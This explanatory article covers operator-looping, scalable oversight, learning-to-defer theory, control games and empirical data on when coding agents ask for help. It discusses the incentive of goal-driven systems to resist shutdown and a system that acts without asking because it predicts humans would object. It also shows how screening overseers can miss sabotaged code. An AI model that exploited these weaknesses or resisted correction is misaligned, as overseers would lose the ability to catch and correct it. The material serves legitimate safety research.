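# Operator-Looping: Handing Cognitive Work Back to Humans, and How Far Humans Can Check AI Reasoning

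## What is operator-looping, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Operator-looping is the design principle that an AI system should leave a thinking step to its operators when the step is especially important or dangerous and they are able to do it themselves. The operators are the people who run the system and are responsible for what it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, proposed the principle in 2022 as one safeguard among many for systems whose builders cannot be sure that they have built them correctly.

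Take a hospital research group that asks an AI system to plan the first trial of a new drug in patients. The plan breaks into steps that differ a great deal in how much depends on them and how long a person would need for them. The group might divide them like this:

| Step | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the laboratory data and the reports of earlier trials | System | Thousands of pages, which would take a person months |
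| Choose the main outcome, the measurement that decides whether the drug worked | Operators | Most later steps depend on it, and a few clinicians can settle it in an afternoon |
| Calculate how many patients the trial needs | System | Standard formulas, which a statistician can rerun |
| Set the first dose | Operators | An error can injure people, and a pharmacologist can work the dose out from the data |
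| Write the rules for stopping the trial early | Operators | They fix how much harm the group will accept |
| Draft the protocol, consent forms and schedule | System | Long, routine and easy to correct |

When the system reaches one of the operators' rows, it stops and passes the step to them. This is the hand-over. The pharmacologist does not receive a proposed dose to sign. She receives the data, works out a dose, and the system carries on from her figure. (The system did choose which studies to put in front of her, so her step is less independent than the table makes it look.)

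### Yudkowsky's principle and its four conditions

Operator-looping comes from *Project Lawful*, a long novel that Yudkowsky co-wrote online. In it, a fictional civilisation has planned how it would build a limited and imperfect AI if an emergency forced it to build one in a hurry. The novel covers operator-looping in two sentences. Yudkowsky first concedes that if the operators could do the system's whole job, nobody would need the system. He then sets four conditions for having people take over one part of the job. The part must be a "key or dangerous cognitive subtask", the operators must be able to do it, their doing it must not slow the system so much that the system becomes useless, and the step must be legible, which means that a person can follow the reasoning and find a mistake in it.

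All four conditions must hold at once. In the drug trial, reading the literature fails the condition on delay, and drafting the consent forms fails the one on importance. A step can also be dangerous but include no work that humans can take over. If the system picked this drug from ten million candidate molecules by a scoring process that no chemist can follow, the operators cannot do the scoring themselves.

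Yudkowsky sets no thresholds, and the most important one missing is for delay. "Useless" is a lenient standard. A government with a single emergency task might accept a system that runs twenty times slower because its operators do parts of the work. A company with competitors would probably give up on hand-overs well before that.

### Where the principle sits among other safeguards

Yudkowsky's list as a whole describes corrigibility, a concept that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Corrigibility*. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. A system usually achieves less of its goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one, so having a goal gives it a reason to prevent both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where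 three of the four authors worked, describes the paper's central case as a shutdown button. *Corrigibility* analyses utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) meant to make an agent shut down safely when someone presses the button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press.

Corrigibility in this sense is about how a system behaves when people intervene. Operator-looping reduces how often they would need to intervene, because the system never does some of the riskiest thinking.

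Operator-looping is tenth in a list of fifteen safeguards. Several others limit what the system aims at and how hard it searches: its task should be bounded in time and effort, it should settle for adequate solutions, and its plans should have few side effects. The ninth is conceptual legibility, meaning that the system should think in concepts that its operators could describe briefly in their own terms. The two belong together because a system whose thinking does not already have this form has to compose an explanation designed to make the operators feel that they understand, which Yudkowsky considers obviously dangerous.

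Operator-looping fits less well with another entry on the list. Yudkowsky also wants the system not to model other minds in accurate detail, partly for fear of what a hostile mind might do to a system that simulates it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI who reviewed the list in 2024, objected that operator-looping requires some model of what the operators can do. Designers can reduce the conflict by fixing the hand-over points beforehand, as in the table. The system then doesn't need to model the pharmacologist's abilities, but this covers only the steps the designers foresaw.

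### Harms's doubt

Harms also had a more basic reservation, which was that the name "operator-looping" suggests to him something more familiar, a system in which a human decides on or approves the actions. In his own list of corrigible behaviours he calls this "principal-looping", the principal being whoever the system answers to. He illustrates it with a household AI that has built a factory for its owner and finds a toxic by-product accumulating. The AI suspects that the owner will order it to ignore the problem, but instead of acting on that guess, it tells him about the material, the options and their likely consequences, and leaves the decision to him. Harms also describes an AI that involves its owner too much. Ordered to draw cats, it questions him in detail before every picture and follows him out of the room to keep him involved. Harms classes this as behaviour that is not corrigible.

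Harms reads Yudkowsky's principle as covering any thinking step that a system could reasonably outsource to humans. Harms thinks keeping people informed and involved in key decisions is clearly part of corrigibility, but he is not convinced that outsourcing every such step is worth the distraction from that core. He said he would like to see an example where it is, and the passage in *Project Lawful* does not contain one.

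Answering Harms would require a task where operators fail if they only approve a step but succeed if they do it themselves. This is most likely when the decisive choice is made before the operators are asked to approve anything. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with their own tools), lists this as one of the ways approval prompts fail. Suppose the trial-planning system chooses a blood marker as the main outcome because the marker responds quickly and keeps the trial small. By the time the operators see a finished protocol, the number of patients, the schedule and the budget all depend on that choice. Someone who checks these parts against each other will find them consistent, but a clinician who had chosen the outcome herself would probably have asked whether patients with a better blood marker live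 any longer.

Showing people the plan earlier helps, but only somewhat. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning interface for coding agents, points out that a list of steps shows a reviewer what the agent intends to do but not which steps rest on guesses. It cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan before execution can increase misplaced trust. It also cites interviews in which experienced developers sometimes reviewed less code by assuming that the agent had followed the plan.

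This is evidence against badly timed or superficial approval, and Harms could accept all of it. He could reply that the system should ask about the main outcome when it is being chosen and lay out the alternatives. Rebutting this would require showing that people who do a step themselves get better results than people who approve a well-timed proposal for it, and that the gain is large enough to justify the attention taken from other decisions. Such a gain seems plausible for choosing a trial's main outcome, where a ready-made proposal can anchor the discussion, but quite implausible for calculating the number of patients.

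### Four things a person can do

The dispute is partly about which job the human has. People working with an AI system can do a step, approve an action, verify a result or rate outputs for training, and the phrase "human in the loop" covers all four.

Operator-looping asks a human to do a step of the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes this role in a framework that sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. (Its "operator" is narrower than the word as used here and means a user who directs all of the work and calls on the agent for help.) In the paper's running example, a user requests a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the collaborator level, the user gives the agent the reading and summarising but forms the hypotheses and analyses the datasets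 personally. This is operator-looping, though the paper doesn't use the term. Feng and colleagues recommend this division when the agent is unreliable at some kinds of task, or when people gain something from doing the work, such as a skill, whereas Yudkowsky's motive is danger. Their framework does support him on one point, because it treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can build a very capable agent that still does not do certain steps.

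Some existing tools allow this kind of sharing. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system in which the user and the agent write the plan together. It hypothesizes that this could help because users know things about how the task should go, may plan better than the agent in some fields, and can watch the execution less closely once they have seen the plan. The last of these may not be a benefit, given that the developers in the *Waypoint* interviews relaxed in just this way.

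Approving an action means giving or withholding permission for something the system has already worked out. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent at the approver level that picks a format for a report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas an agent at the consultant level asks what the user wants from the report. They worry that disengaged approvers will approve requests without checking them, and that a system with aims of its own could exploit this to win consent for risky actions. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when AI agents should ask before acting. The model must choose between acting, asking for authorisation, requesting missing facts and refusing. It can therefore ask a person for permission or information, but it has no option to pass them the judgement itself, which Yudkowsky's principle would often require.

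Verification means establishing that a piece of work is correct, as distinct from producing it. For example, a statistician can verify a trial's patient numbers by rerunning the calculation after the system has finished, even if she didn't plan the trial. In practice, approval and verification can easily happen separately. A manager can authorise a payment without checking the sum, and an auditor can check the sum without having the power to authorise anything.

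Rating outputs for training affects a model's future work instead of the work at hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's outputs, and developers then train the model to produce outputs like those people rate highly. A poor rating for a trial plan doesn't stop that plan, but it changes how the model writes later ones. A rater's mistakes also affect those later plans. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats mistakes that come from too little time, attention or care as tractable. It treats poor feedback on hard examples, which people can give even with perfect information and extended time, as a fundamental problem.

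### Scalable oversight

Operators who cannot do a step still have to decide whether to trust it. This leads to the larger problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI whose work is too hard, too fast or too plentiful for people to judge directly. The term also covers the methods meant to solve the problem.

The problem was originally that evaluating a system's behaviour correctly, for example by consulting a human, could take too much time or money to do often. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A system that gets few such evaluations has to extrapolate from them and may do so badly. Their example is an office cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle each case, but the robot cannot ask about every object. One remedy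 they suggest is to let the system request an evaluation when it would learn the most, and otherwise rely on signals that are easier to obtain.

Six years later, the emphasis had moved to evaluators' ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills relevant to a task. More money does not solve this problem, because the evaluator may be wrong however much one spends. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, names both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour being evaluated as sources of difficulty. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses the harder problem of supervising training accurately when the tasks are too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

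Solving one of the two difficulties would not solve the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that even if people could tell whether any given action was acceptable, checking every action of a very powerful model would still cost too much. Developers therefore increasingly delegate the checking to a judge, a cheaper AI model that decides whether the main system's output is acceptable. Judges can cover far more cases than people can, but they are less accurate than careful human oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

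Each of Yudkowsky's conditions raises a question about what people can do, or how fast. A dangerous step can be handed to a person only if somebody or something recognises the danger before the step is done. Amodei and colleagues saw this difficulty in the simpler case of an agent that checks risky actions with a human, because the agent itself must be a good judge of which actions are risky. A deferral rule, which decides which cases go to a person, has the same problem.

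The condition that operators be able to do the step is hard to meet with the systems that Bowman and colleagues have in mind. If the system is better than its operators at nearly everything a task involves, handing a step back to them may make the result worse. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when information is too complex for users to understand, involving them may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

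The total delay depends on the number of hand-overs as well as the length of each one. Three hand-overs in a trial plan add a few days. An agent that makes a thousand consequential choices an hour cannot stop for each of them, and as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes, requiring confirmation for every action can defeat the purpose of delegating. The system also needs something safe to do while it waits, which Amodei and colleagues list as a separate challenge. In a story by Harms, a household AI cornered by a journalist and unable to reach its owner gives bland, non-committal answers and hurries home to report. A system that controls a chemical plant may have no similarly safe option while it waits.

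Legibility depends on the reader as well as the text. Even a readable account of a step may not describe how the system actually arrived at it.

The drug trial was an easy case in all of these respects. It had few vital steps, and they were slow and could be done by ordinary specialists. As systems become faster and more capable, the conditions on ability and delay will rule out more steps, and these won't necessarily be the harmless ones. People may still be able to check some of the steps they can no longer do, and operators would then only verify those steps.

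## How can an AI system tell when to ask a person?

The drug-trial group chose in advance which steps to hand over to people. A system that meets steps nobody foresaw needs a rule for when to defer to a person, and the simplest such rule compares two expected losses.

Let *s* be the chance that the system gets a step right and *h* the chance that a person does. A mistake costs *L*, and asking costs *c* in working time and delay. If the system does the step itself, the expected cost is (1 − *s*)*L*. If it asks, the expected cost is (1 − *h*)*L* + *c*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

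*h* − *s* > *c* / *L*

The system should ask when the person's advantage, meaning how much more likely the person is to be right, exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. Suppose the system would choose a safe first dose with probability 0.90 and the pharmacologist with probability 0.97. An afternoon of her time costs $1,000 and a wrong dose costs $1 million. Her advantage is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.001, so the system should ask. A clumsy sentence in a consent form costs only $500 to fix. If asking costs $100, the ratio is 0.2, so the system should ask only if the person is more than 20 percentage points more likely to get the sentence right.

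This formula includes three of Yudkowsky's four conditions, importance (*L*), ability (*h*) and delay (*c*), but not legibility. However large *L* is, the system never hands a step to a person who is more likely than the system to get it wrong. Yudkowsky might well object, because mistakes by a system that may have been built wrongly could do far more damage than a pharmacologist's slip. Weighting the two kinds of mistake separately answers this objection, because a person who errs more often can then still be the better choice.

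The arithmetic is trivial. The hard part is estimating *s* and *h* for a step that nobody has done yet.

### Confidence thresholds and learning to defer

The oldest approach estimates only *s*. Chow's rule, from 1970, sets a fixed penalty for declining to answer, and the system answers only when it is confident enough that answering has a lower expected penalty. If the person is always right, the formula above reduces to this rule, and the system asks whenever *s* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question with a penalty of 0.2. The system answers "yes" if it gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, answers "no" if that probability is below 0.2, and otherwise declines. It doesn't need an exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 both lead it to answer "yes".

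A fixed penalty for asking a person is wrong when the person's accuracy varies from case to case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that screens for melanoma and passes uncertain cases to a doctor, who can run more tests. The model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it passes them on. But if the doctor is even worse at these, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. The same applies if the doctor's judgements are biased against some group of patients.

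Their solution, learning to defer, trains the model on the errors that the model and the doctor make together. For each training case, the model makes a prediction and decides whether to pass the case to the doctor. If it passes, the penalty is the doctor's error on that case instead of a constant. Madras and colleagues prove that the constant penalty is a special case of their method, in which the person's expected error is the same on every case. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers (one accurate, one heavily biased, one inconsistent) because data on real decisions was hard to obtain.

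Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when asking the expert carries no penalty and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also show that a developer can get poor results by training the model alone, training a second model to predict when the expert is right, and comparing the two confidence scores. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only separate the classes with a straight line. If the model is trained alone, its line is fitted to both groups and will probably not separate the classes in either. If the model and the deferral rule are trained together, the model can fit the smaller group well and leave the larger one to the expert.

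They train the model and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as one more possible label. The training loss rewards the model for choosing the correct label and, on cases the expert got right, for choosing "defer" as well. They prove that minimising this loss leads to the best rule, but the proof assumes the model can be any function, while their own example depends on the model being limited. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), which extends the method to several experts, notes that the loss lacks a guarantee for limited models. Minimising it may not find a model and deferral rule that together make no errors, even when the limited family contains such a pair.

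The bigger problem for operator-looping is a lack of data. Learning to defer requires a record of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers. A hospital has thousands of such cases for skin lesions but none for the first human dose of a new drug. The steps that Yudkowsky most wants people to do are likely to be similarly rare.

### When one mistake is final

To collect such a record, a system must also be able to recover from its errors. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions. In one world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every time, and a single use of *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it acts, so every method of trial and error fails badly in at least one of them. Kosoy calls the state with no exit a trap. Most theory of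 learning by trial and error assumes that there are no traps, or that the agent starts again after each attempt. These assumptions don't hold in surgery or when controlling a spacecraft.

Kosoy's agent can delegate an action to an advisor and watch what she does. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never walks into a trap and that in every state she has at least some minimum probability of taking the best long-run action. She can therefore be mediocre as long as she is safe. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because she takes only safe ones. Otherwise the agent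 delegates, and her choice becomes evidence about which hypotheses are true. (Some risk remains, because the agent drops very improbable hypotheses and might drop the true one.)

Kosoy measures performance by regret, the difference between the agent's reward and the reward the best policy would have received. Total regret grows at most as the three-quarters power of the agent's planning horizon, and with high probability the number of delegations grows only as the one-quarter power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent delegates about ten times as many decisions in total, and its regret per step falls to about a tenth. The proof covers only worlds with a finite number of states.

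*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops that restriction. Its agent ranks a countable set of world models by probability, and the set can include every computable model. The agent keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed share of the total, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across them. To decide whether to ask, it draws one model of the world and one model of its mentor at random and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

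This pessimism keeps the agent from causing events that have never happened before. For any such event, the agent can construct a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event occurs, no observation can favour the true model over this one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the model in its set, assigns a worst-case value of zero to any plan that causes the event, and does something else or asks a person. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or even be able to recognise it. The designers can make the probability that the agent is the first to cause the event as small as they like.

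Cohen and Hutter show that the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor in the long run. Their only assumption about the mentor is that its policy is among those the agent considers possible. Safety requires stronger assumptions, because the mentor can still cause the event. The probability of asking goes to zero, but they give no rate, so the decline could take ten years or ten million. The agent as defined can run only with very simple models of the world.

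In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) rely on similarity to avoid this intractable reasoning over models. They assume that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk limited by the distance between the two. They call this local generalization. They don't need the mentor to be perfect, because they compare the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe with the mentor's.

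The first result is negative: in general, an agent whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when its mentor never would. The proof divides the space of situations into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the next. An agent that rarely asks must guess in most sections, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up. The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes did no lasting harm. The adversary that picks the situations may also have to be somewhat random. Under these conditions, the agent uses a standard learning algorithm that occasionally asks at random. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the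 algorithm proposes.

As the number of steps *T* grows, the agent's added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks both go to zero. How quickly they do so depends heavily on *n*, the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks on at most a share *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2) of steps. Over a million steps, that is 10% with one feature, about 72% with ten, and about 97% with a hundred. Real systems face situations with far more than a hundred features, so the guarantee allows them to ask at almost every step, though they may ask less often in practice.

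An agent that does nothing may be perfectly safe without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier result to total reward, in environments where actions have lasting effects and the agent may never see the same state twice. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and, as in the earlier result, the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero. The guarantee is only that the agent will match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can learn to do better than a mediocre advisor.

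In all of these designs the person supplies the action and the agent carries it out or copies it, so they are forms of operator-looping rather than approval. Cohen and Hutter prefer operator-looping because a mentor asked for approval may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if it is so complicated that the mentor would never stumble into it alone. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it partly answers Harms, who wanted a case in which doing a step is better than approving it. For example, a pharmacologist who works out a dose in the usual way will probably stay within familiar practice, but she might approve a harmful, exotic dosing scheme if she only reviewed it.

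The theorems also assume that the mentor is always there and answers at once.

### The Oversight Game

The mentors in these proofs have no other work, but a real supervisor has to decide when to pay attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes that decision in its model. At each step the system chooses to act or to ask, and at the same moment the human chooses to trust or to oversee. If the system asks and the human oversees, she can keep the proposed action, replace it or shut the system down. In every other case the proposed action goes ahead, so she cannot override a system that chooses to act, even when she is overseeing.

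Overman and Bayati study when the system can safely ask the human less. They assume that the interaction between the two players, human and system, is a potential game. This means that when one player alone changes behaviour, a single shared quantity, the potential, changes by the same amount as that player's value. Each player's value is then the potential plus a term that depends only on what the other player does.

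If the system switches from asking to acting in one situation and gains by it, the potential must have risen, because the human hasn't changed her behaviour and the system's extra term is therefore the same as before. The human's value changes by that rise plus any change in her own extra term, so she cannot lose as long as her extra term does not fall when the system stops asking. Overman and Bayati call this condition the ask-burden assumption. It excludes people who benefit from the questions themselves, for example because answering keeps them in practice.

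The shared potential is a much stronger assumption. Designers can satisfy it by giving both players the same reward, but the theorem is then nearly trivial, because anything that raises one player's value raises the other's by definition. The approximate version is more informative. If each player also has private interests worth at most *κ* per step, and *γ* is the discount factor for future rewards, the human can lose at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*) when the system gains by acting alone. With *κ* at 0.01 and *γ* at 0.99, the maximum loss is 4, compared with a total value of 100 for a reward of 1 at every step. Small differences of interest therefore do limited harm, but the theorem does not cover a system whose aims are quite different from the human's.

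### Adjusting caution after each harm

Every rule so far needs a setting, such as how much to discourage asking or how pessimistic to be, and the right value is rarely clear. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set it from experience. A main agent scores the available actions by its own preferences. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, score the same actions and a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The more an action's scores differ from the baseline's, the larger its penalty. The system takes the action with the highest value of preference minus *λ* times penalty, where *λ* is the level of caution.

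After each step, *λ* changes in proportion to the harm observed minus a target rate the user chooses. With a target of 5%, a full-sized harm raises *λ* 19 times as much as one safe step lowers it, so caution holds steady if one step in twenty goes wrong. In the long run, the rate of harm stays at or below the target even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that enough caution eventually stops the harm. Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, using weaker overseers and a stronger agent that they had deliberately made harmful. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that records ethical violations. The rate of violations was close to the target in both tests.

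The method suits errors that are frequent and tolerable. It becomes more cautious only after someone notices that harm has occurred, and a 5% target would be far too high for fatal doses. Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast, starts out cautious and does not need to learn from disasters.

### When coding agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 interactive sessions, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more as tasks became harder, but the agent's own stops to ask questions increased faster and were more frequent than the interruptions.

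That is roughly the pattern the basic rule predicts if harder tasks lower *s* by more than they lower *h*. Asking also causes little delay here, since the median turn (one stretch of work by the agent) lasts about 45 seconds and the user is often still at the keyboard. But the longest 0.1% of turns had grown to over 45 minutes by January 2026, and a question asked during one of those may go unanswered for a while.

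To find the reasons, Anthropic had Claude itself sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were these:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
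| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The largest item on the agent's side, asking the user to choose between options, comes closest to a hand-over, though the agent has already drawn up the options. Most of the agent's other items are requests for something it lacks, such as a password. The largest item on the users' side, supplying missing context, is more worrying, because the agent probably should have asked some of those users for that context.

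Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. The data also doesn't measure whether the answers improved the work. A count of questions leaves out times when the agent should have asked but didn't, and nobody noticed.

Permission prompts are a separate mechanism that depends on the type of action, not on the agent's doubts. According to the AI Agent Index entry *Claude Code*, the agent needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside its starting folder. Users can switch this off. Anthropic found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have moved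 from approving each action to watching for problems. In the wider traffic from Anthropic's business customers, people had some involvement in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the complex ones. Anthropic says this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, uses a separate model to screen the agent's actions. When that model blocks an action, it returns an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way without involving anyone. Cursor says about 7% of chats with this screening interrupt the user at least once. Some of its business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Although one figure is a share of chats and the other a share of actions, the difference probably reflects far fewer stops.

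### Training a model to ask

Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but doesn't describe the method. Overman and Bayati describe a method in which the system and its overseer share a reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties each time the system asks or the overseer steps in. Because a system that always asks accumulates small penalties and one that never asks sometimes incurs the large one, the system scores best by asking only where there is danger.

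The first test of this used a grid world where an agent had learned an efficient route before patches of lava appeared on it. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know where the goal was, and picked a random safe move when asked. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the agent still reached its goal. So the helper does not have to be better than the agent at the whole task. However, the agent and the human still used oversight on about 28% of steps.

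The larger test used 144 tasks built from ToolEmu, a collection of scenarios in which an AI assistant is given vague instructions and uses tools such as email or payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without giving an amount or saying whether to buy or sell. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned to decide whether to act or ask, and a second copy learned to decide whether to trust or oversee. After training on 114 of the tasks, the system asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones.

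These figures are excellent, but the problem was easier than the real one. The researchers had marked the risky points in advance and assigned a probability and a size to each harm, so training penalized the model for dangers they had already thought of. The overseer was also a language model, which had no other work and did not get tired. A human who gets a stream of questions may start approving them without paying attention.

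Benchmarks that test when agents should ask before acting need the same kind of labels. DelegationBench, for example, can penalise both needless and missing questions only because its designers have decided which choice is right in each case. An agent could do well on such a test and still miss a danger that the designers didn't anticipate.

### Systems that do not ask

The most serious weakness of all these rules is that the system usually applies them to itself, using its own estimate of its accuracy. Suppose it has a 60% chance of getting a step right but estimates 99%, and a person would be right 90% of the time. If asking is 5% as bad as making an error, the system should hand the step over, because the person is 30 points more likely to be right. But the system calculates that the person is 9 points less likely to be right, so it goes ahead without asking, even though it asks often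 about steps it doubts.

The theorems exclude the problem by assumption. Kosoy's agent needs the truth to be on its list of hypotheses, and Cohen and Hutter's needs the real world to be among its models. Plaut and colleagues' agent can make a mistake when two patients' records look the same but one of them takes an unrecorded medicine. The second patient seems familiar, so the agent copies the earlier dose. The random questions in their algorithm offer some protection because they do not depend on how unfamiliar a case looks. With one feature and a million steps, the agent asks at random on about one step in ten. A developer could add random questions to almost any system, and they would reveal some confident errors, though not necessarily before the first one did damage.

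A system that resists correction is harder to deal with, because it may predict that a person would choose differently and for that reason act without asking. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that safety in their game depends on the system voluntarily accepting oversight, since the human cannot intervene unless the system asks.

The alternative is to have something outside the system decide when to ask, as Cursor does with its screening model and Overman and Bayati do with their overseers. The agent's own reluctance to ask then matters much less. But an outside rule works only if the overseers' scores change when an action is dangerous. If every overseer gives sabotaged code the same score as the cautious baseline, the penalty is zero, and multiplying it by a higher level of caution still gives zero.

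## Does giving people the hard cases improve the result?

A deferral rule can pick out exactly the cases that are hard for a system and still lower overall accuracy, because people may do even worse on those cases. The change in overall accuracy is the share of cases that go to people multiplied by the people's accuracy advantage on those cases (the *h* − *s* of the basic rule). If a system hands over 10% of its cases, overall accuracy rises by 2 points when people are 20 points more accurate on them and falls by 2 points when people are 20 points less accurate.

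### The DeepMind fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured both quantities at Google DeepMind by studying how to check whether a chatbot's sentences are true, a job that AI developers need done in bulk. The 1,918 sentences came from answers Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

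The AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model. The researchers trained it to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict, and they ran it 50 times on every sentence. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict became its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of sentences. The researchers also recruited 475 people online, without selecting for skill at fact-checking. Individually these people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences. (The paper's appendix puts the majority vote at 84.7%.)

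People were therefore worse overall. But on 280 sentences the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, and there it was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the people's majority vote. Passing these sentences to people adds

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 points

and takes the total from 87.7% to 89.3%. That is about 30 more correct verdicts for roughly 1,500 human ratings. At the raters' average speed of 25 an hour, each extra correct verdict took about two hours of work.

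The gain depended on two conditions. First, the AI rater's confidence had to be calibrated, meaning that it was right more often when it was more confident. If its confidence had been unrelated to its accuracy, the 280 sentences would have been an ordinary sample, on which people do 7 points worse than the AI, and handing them over would have lowered overall accuracy by about one point. Second, people and the AI had to make different errors. The AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on the 280 hard sentences than on the full set, while people's was only 9 points lower. If people's accuracy had also fallen by 27 points, they would have been right on about 53% of the hard sentences, and handing them over would again have lowered overall accuracy.

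The 1.6-point gain is probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold that did best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

### Evidence without verdicts

The AI rater's work on a hard sentence includes quotations and reasoning that might help a person, even when its verdict is unreliable. To find out which parts help, the researchers gave nine groups of raters different selections from the AI's output and a tenth group nothing. Three of the groups compare like this on the 280 hard sentences, counting individual ratings:

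| What the raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others in its row. Only search results with quoted evidence improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts led people to over-rely on it: they became more accurate when the AI was right but much less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on four in ten of these sentences, so the harm cancelled most of the benefit. The quotations came word for word from web pages, and raters could use them to reach a different conclusion from the AI's.

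The raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with either its reasoning or a confidence figure, even though the screen warned them that it could be wrong. In a separate test, offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance either. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, avoided over-reliance but did not help them.

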